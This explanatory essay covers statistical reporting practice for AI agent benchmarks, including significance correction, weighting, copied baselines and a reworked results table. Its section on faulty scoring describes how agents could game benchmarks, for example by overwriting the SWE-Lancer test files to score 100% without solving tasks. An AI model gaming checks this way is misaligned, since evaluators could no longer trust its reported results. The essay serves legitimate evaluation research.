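Chandrahas shows the effect of correcting for multiple comparisons, using nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking are not significant. These gaps are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant if tested alone, with *p* roughly between 0.02 and 0.03. The results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests. Paired tests might have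 separated more of the models.

The library always uses a bootstrap to compute its interval for the difference between two models, which is unreliable for test sets as small as 20 tasks. Its exact McNemar test and Wilson intervals are safer at that size. The library also can't detect that two scores came from different prompts or different agent software.

### Weights and alternative overall scores

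A paper that reports an overall score should state the weights, explain where they came from and, if possible, choose them before the results are known. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) recommends that comparisons of agents also state how they treat ties and missing results.

In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues published their formula and divisors, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the paper full marks for describing the benchmark. But the divisors came from the same results that Liu and colleagues were combining, so the weights are fixed in advance only for later papers that reuse them. If fixed weights work poorly, as with the puzzles, researchers can publish a second score with better weights and say that they chose those weights afterwards.

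Reporting the overall score under two weighting rules takes almost no extra work. FLYAOC's main score gives every fact equal weight so that genes with many known facts count more, because an automated system would save the most work on those genes. A second score gives every gene equal weight, so readers can check whether the conclusions depend on the weighting. If two agents swap ranks between the two scores, the table shouldn't present either as the winner.

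Publishing the parts of an overall score also helps readers catch mistakes. The parts published by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi show that the score for agent software raises the overall average of the agent papers. These papers average 0.44 on that item, and without it their overall average would fall from 0.38 to 0.36. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the item lowers the average, since the older tests have no such score.

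### Bold type and extra decimals

Many tables print the highest number in each column in bold, whatever the margin. AgentEvol leads its strongest baseline by one task in AgentGym's database column and by 11 tasks in the Movie column, but bold type would mark both leads the same way.

A better rule is to bold every agent that the data can't separate from the best one. Under this rule, a single bold number is justified in one case in AgentTime's main table. GPT-6 Astra's working time typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18 (interval 1.11 to 1.25), while the next agent missed by a factor of 1.77 (interval 1.59 to 1.95).

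Extra decimals make small tests look more precise than they are. AstroAgentBench ran the same agent three times on one set of five problems, and the average scores were 43.83, 26.87 and 33.99. The digits after the decimal point are meaningless when the score can move by 17 points between runs. Readers can sometimes use the decimals to work out an unpublished count, but printing the count makes this unnecessary.

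### Copied baselines and environments chosen late

Researchers often save money by copying competing agents' scores from other papers, but those scores may come from a different setup, as with the two database scores for GPT-3.5 in AgentBench and AgentTuning. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their audit after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. The scores came from two reports on runs with different agent software, and after an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which one to cite.

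Reuel and colleagues measured how often readers could check a score against a second source. In their database of about 102,000 results, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences probably have good explanations, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to explain a difference.

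Rerunning every baseline is the best solution, but often the most expensive. Researchers can instead mark copied scores and name their source. If a copied score matters to the main claim, they can rerun that agent on a few dozen tasks and see whether the result is close.

The choice of environments can bias a table even if every number in it is correct. Suppose researchers test their own agent against an equally good one in 12 environments, then report only six. There is a 61% chance that their agent leads in at least six, which would let them publish a table where it wins every column. If they had chosen the six environments in advance, the chance of winning them all would have been 1.6%. This can happen without dishonesty, because it is easy to find reasons why a disappointing environment was unsuitable.

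A mixed table is more reliable when researchers set the list of tests before the main runs and report any later omission with the reason. AgentGym left out three environments for lack of training data, a reason that doesn't depend on the scores. Zhang and Mei's team credits BrowserGym with documenting which tests it left out to save money.

### When the scoring itself is wrong

All these practices assume that a task marked as a success really was one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this is often false. They examined 17 widely used agent benchmarks, collected known problems and advice from related fields such as software testing, and combined these with their own experience of building benchmarks to produce the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*,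 a blog post about the project.

The checklist has three parts. The first covers whether an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The second covers whether the scoring program identifies success correctly, and the third covers reporting, including statistical significance and comparisons with suitable baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with the tasks, seven had problems with the scoring and none met all the reporting criteria. On UIUC Kang Lab's website for the project, τ-bench and OSWorld each score 46.2% for reporting, equivalent to six of the 13 items.

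The best-known error is in τ-bench's airline tasks. In 38% of them, a customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse, so the scoring program counts a run as successful if the booking database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

Confidence intervals could not have revealed this error. If the benchmark had 5,000 such tasks, the interval for an agent that does nothing would run from about 37% to 39%, but the score would still be meaningless. Adding a row for that agent, which costs nothing to run, would have exposed the problem immediately.

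Zhu and colleagues found other errors that needed more detective work:

| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | agents could overwrite the files that test their work | an agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | the tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | about 31 points too high |
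| CVE-Bench (cyberattacks) | the program looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

Errors like these affect some agents more than others. An agent that gives up easily gains more from τ-bench's rule than one that keeps trying. In SWE-bench Verified, some incorrect bug fixes pass the tests, and work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

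Checking every task by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model one task definition at a time and asks it to look for faults. Reading a sample of successful runs is a simpler safeguard, and it would probably have revealed the SWE-Lancer problem if any agent had exploited it.

### What a single run can show

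A common objection is that agent tests cost too much to repeat. Zhang and Mei's team says this is why so many benchmarks lack intervals, since each task can involve many paid calls to a model.

Cost is a serious objection to repeated runs, because few groups could pay for enough of them to detect small improvements. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods that automatically rewrite an agent's software to improve it. The median improvement reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points. Researchers would need 19 complete runs of each method to detect a true gap of that size on ALFWorld with 80% power, and 152 runs to detect a gap of 1.2 points.

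An interval doesn't require repeated runs, because the ordinary standard error already includes chance variation within a run. Zhang and Mei's team calculated FLYAOC's intervals from a single set of runs by resampling the 100 genes. They warn that the intervals don't measure how much the scores would change in a repeat, but this doesn't make them too narrow for a claim about new genes. The team also describes close results as patterns in the scores, without naming a winner.

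Without any more calls to a paid model, a paper with one run per task can report counts and Wilson intervals, compare two agents on the same tasks with McNemar's exact test, and include an agent that does nothing as a baseline. Pass^k scores also need intervals because they are estimated from a limited number of tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks harder, reports no error bars and notes that its pass^k scores capture variation between attempts.

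Intervals can still mislead when a test set is very small. AstroAgentBench has five cases for each kind of problem and calculates its intervals from all 3,125 possible resamples of them. An agent that scores 0 on all five gets an interval with no width, and AstroAgentBench warns that this doesn't prove the agent would fail on other cases. For comparison, the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in five cases is 0% to 43%.

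A single run also can't measure random variation that affects all tasks at once. Training an agent a second time may produce a better or worse one, and testing the first agent on more tasks won't reveal this. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate computers, reports two of its own overclaims to show why replication matters. Its most distinctive result disappeared when the experiment was repeated. Researchers who can do only one training run should therefore limit their claims to the agent they trained.

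Researchers with some money for repeat runs can spend it on one environment. AstroAgentBench repeated five problems with only ten extra runs and found the 17-point swing described above.

### A published table, rewritten

Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compared four ways of organising an agent's work. ReAct is a single agent that thinks and acts in a loop. DepDAG divides the work into steps and can retry a step but can't return to an earlier one. Spec-Cyc and Gen-Cyc can return to any step, with a plan written for each task or for each benchmark. All four used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the scores don't describe what agents can do now. These are four of the published columns:

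| Method | TextCraft-4, SR (%) | ALFWorld, SR (%) | Finance-Agent, SR (%) | ALFWorld, TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 45.5 ± 14.8 | 33.8 ± 0.4 | 12.4 ± 1.3 | 12.9 ± 7.5 |
| DepDAG | 36.4 ± 7.4 | 44.3 ± 2.3 | 10.5 ± 2.7 | 34.7 ± 21.0 |
| Spec-Cyc | 15.2 ± 8.6 | 58.2 ± 4.6 | 14.3 ± 0.0 | 30.2 ± 18.5 |
| Gen-Cyc | 36.4 ± 0.0 | 56.7 ± 3.2 | 15.2 ± 2.7 | 28.7 ± 19.9 |

SR is the success rate and TC is the average number of tool calls in successful runs. For success rates, the number after "±" is the standard deviation between three repetitions of the whole test, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Gen-Cyc's "± 0.0" on TextCraft-4, a set of difficult crafting tasks, means only that it completed four of 11 tasks each time, while ReAct completed three, five and seven. For tool calls, the number after "±" is so large that it probably describes the spread between individual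 runs, which would give the sign two meanings in one table.

The table doesn't give the number of tasks, but we can recover it. Gharzeddine and Saab state elsewhere that TextCraft-4 has 11. Finance-Agent has 50 public questions, some of which they set aside, and 35 is the only number up to 50 that fits all four published percentages. The ALFWorld percentages fit 134 tasks, the size of one of its standard test sets. With these numbers, the columns could have looked like this:

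| | TextCraft-4 | ALFWorld | Finance-Agent | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | success rate | success rate | success rate | average tool calls, successful runs only |
| Tasks × runs | 11 × 3 | 134 × 3 | 35 × 3 | number of successful runs in brackets |
| ReAct | 45% (21–72) | 34% (26–42) | 12% (5–27) | 13 (136) |
| DepDAG | 36% (15–65) | 44% (36–53) | 10% (4–25) | 35 (178) |
| Spec-Cyc | 15% (4–45) | 58% (50–66) | 14% (6–29) | 30 (234) |
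| Gen-Cyc | 36% (15–65) | 57% (48–65) | 15% (7–30) | 29 (228) |

The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals based on the number of tasks. They are somewhat wider than necessary because they don't account for the two extra runs of each task.

On ALFWorld, both methods that can return to earlier steps clearly beat ReAct. Spec-Cyc leads ReAct by 24 points, about four times the standard error even without pairing. It leads DepDAG by 14 points, which is significant on its own (*p* = 0.02) but not after correction for the six possible pairs of methods. On TextCraft-4, even ReAct's 30-point lead over Spec-Cyc could be due to chance. The Finance-Agent results don't distinguish any of the methods, and Gharzeddine and Saab call those differences inconclusive.

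The last column's label should say that it averages tool calls over successful runs only. ReAct appears to use less than half as many calls as the other methods, but it completed only a third of the tasks, and those may have been the easy ones. Gharzeddine and Saab also measure efficiency by dividing the success rate by this average, so their measure leaves out the calls made in failed runs. A fairer comparison would count the calls in all runs, or use only the tasks that all four methods completed. They have released their execution logs, so other researchers may be able to calculate both.
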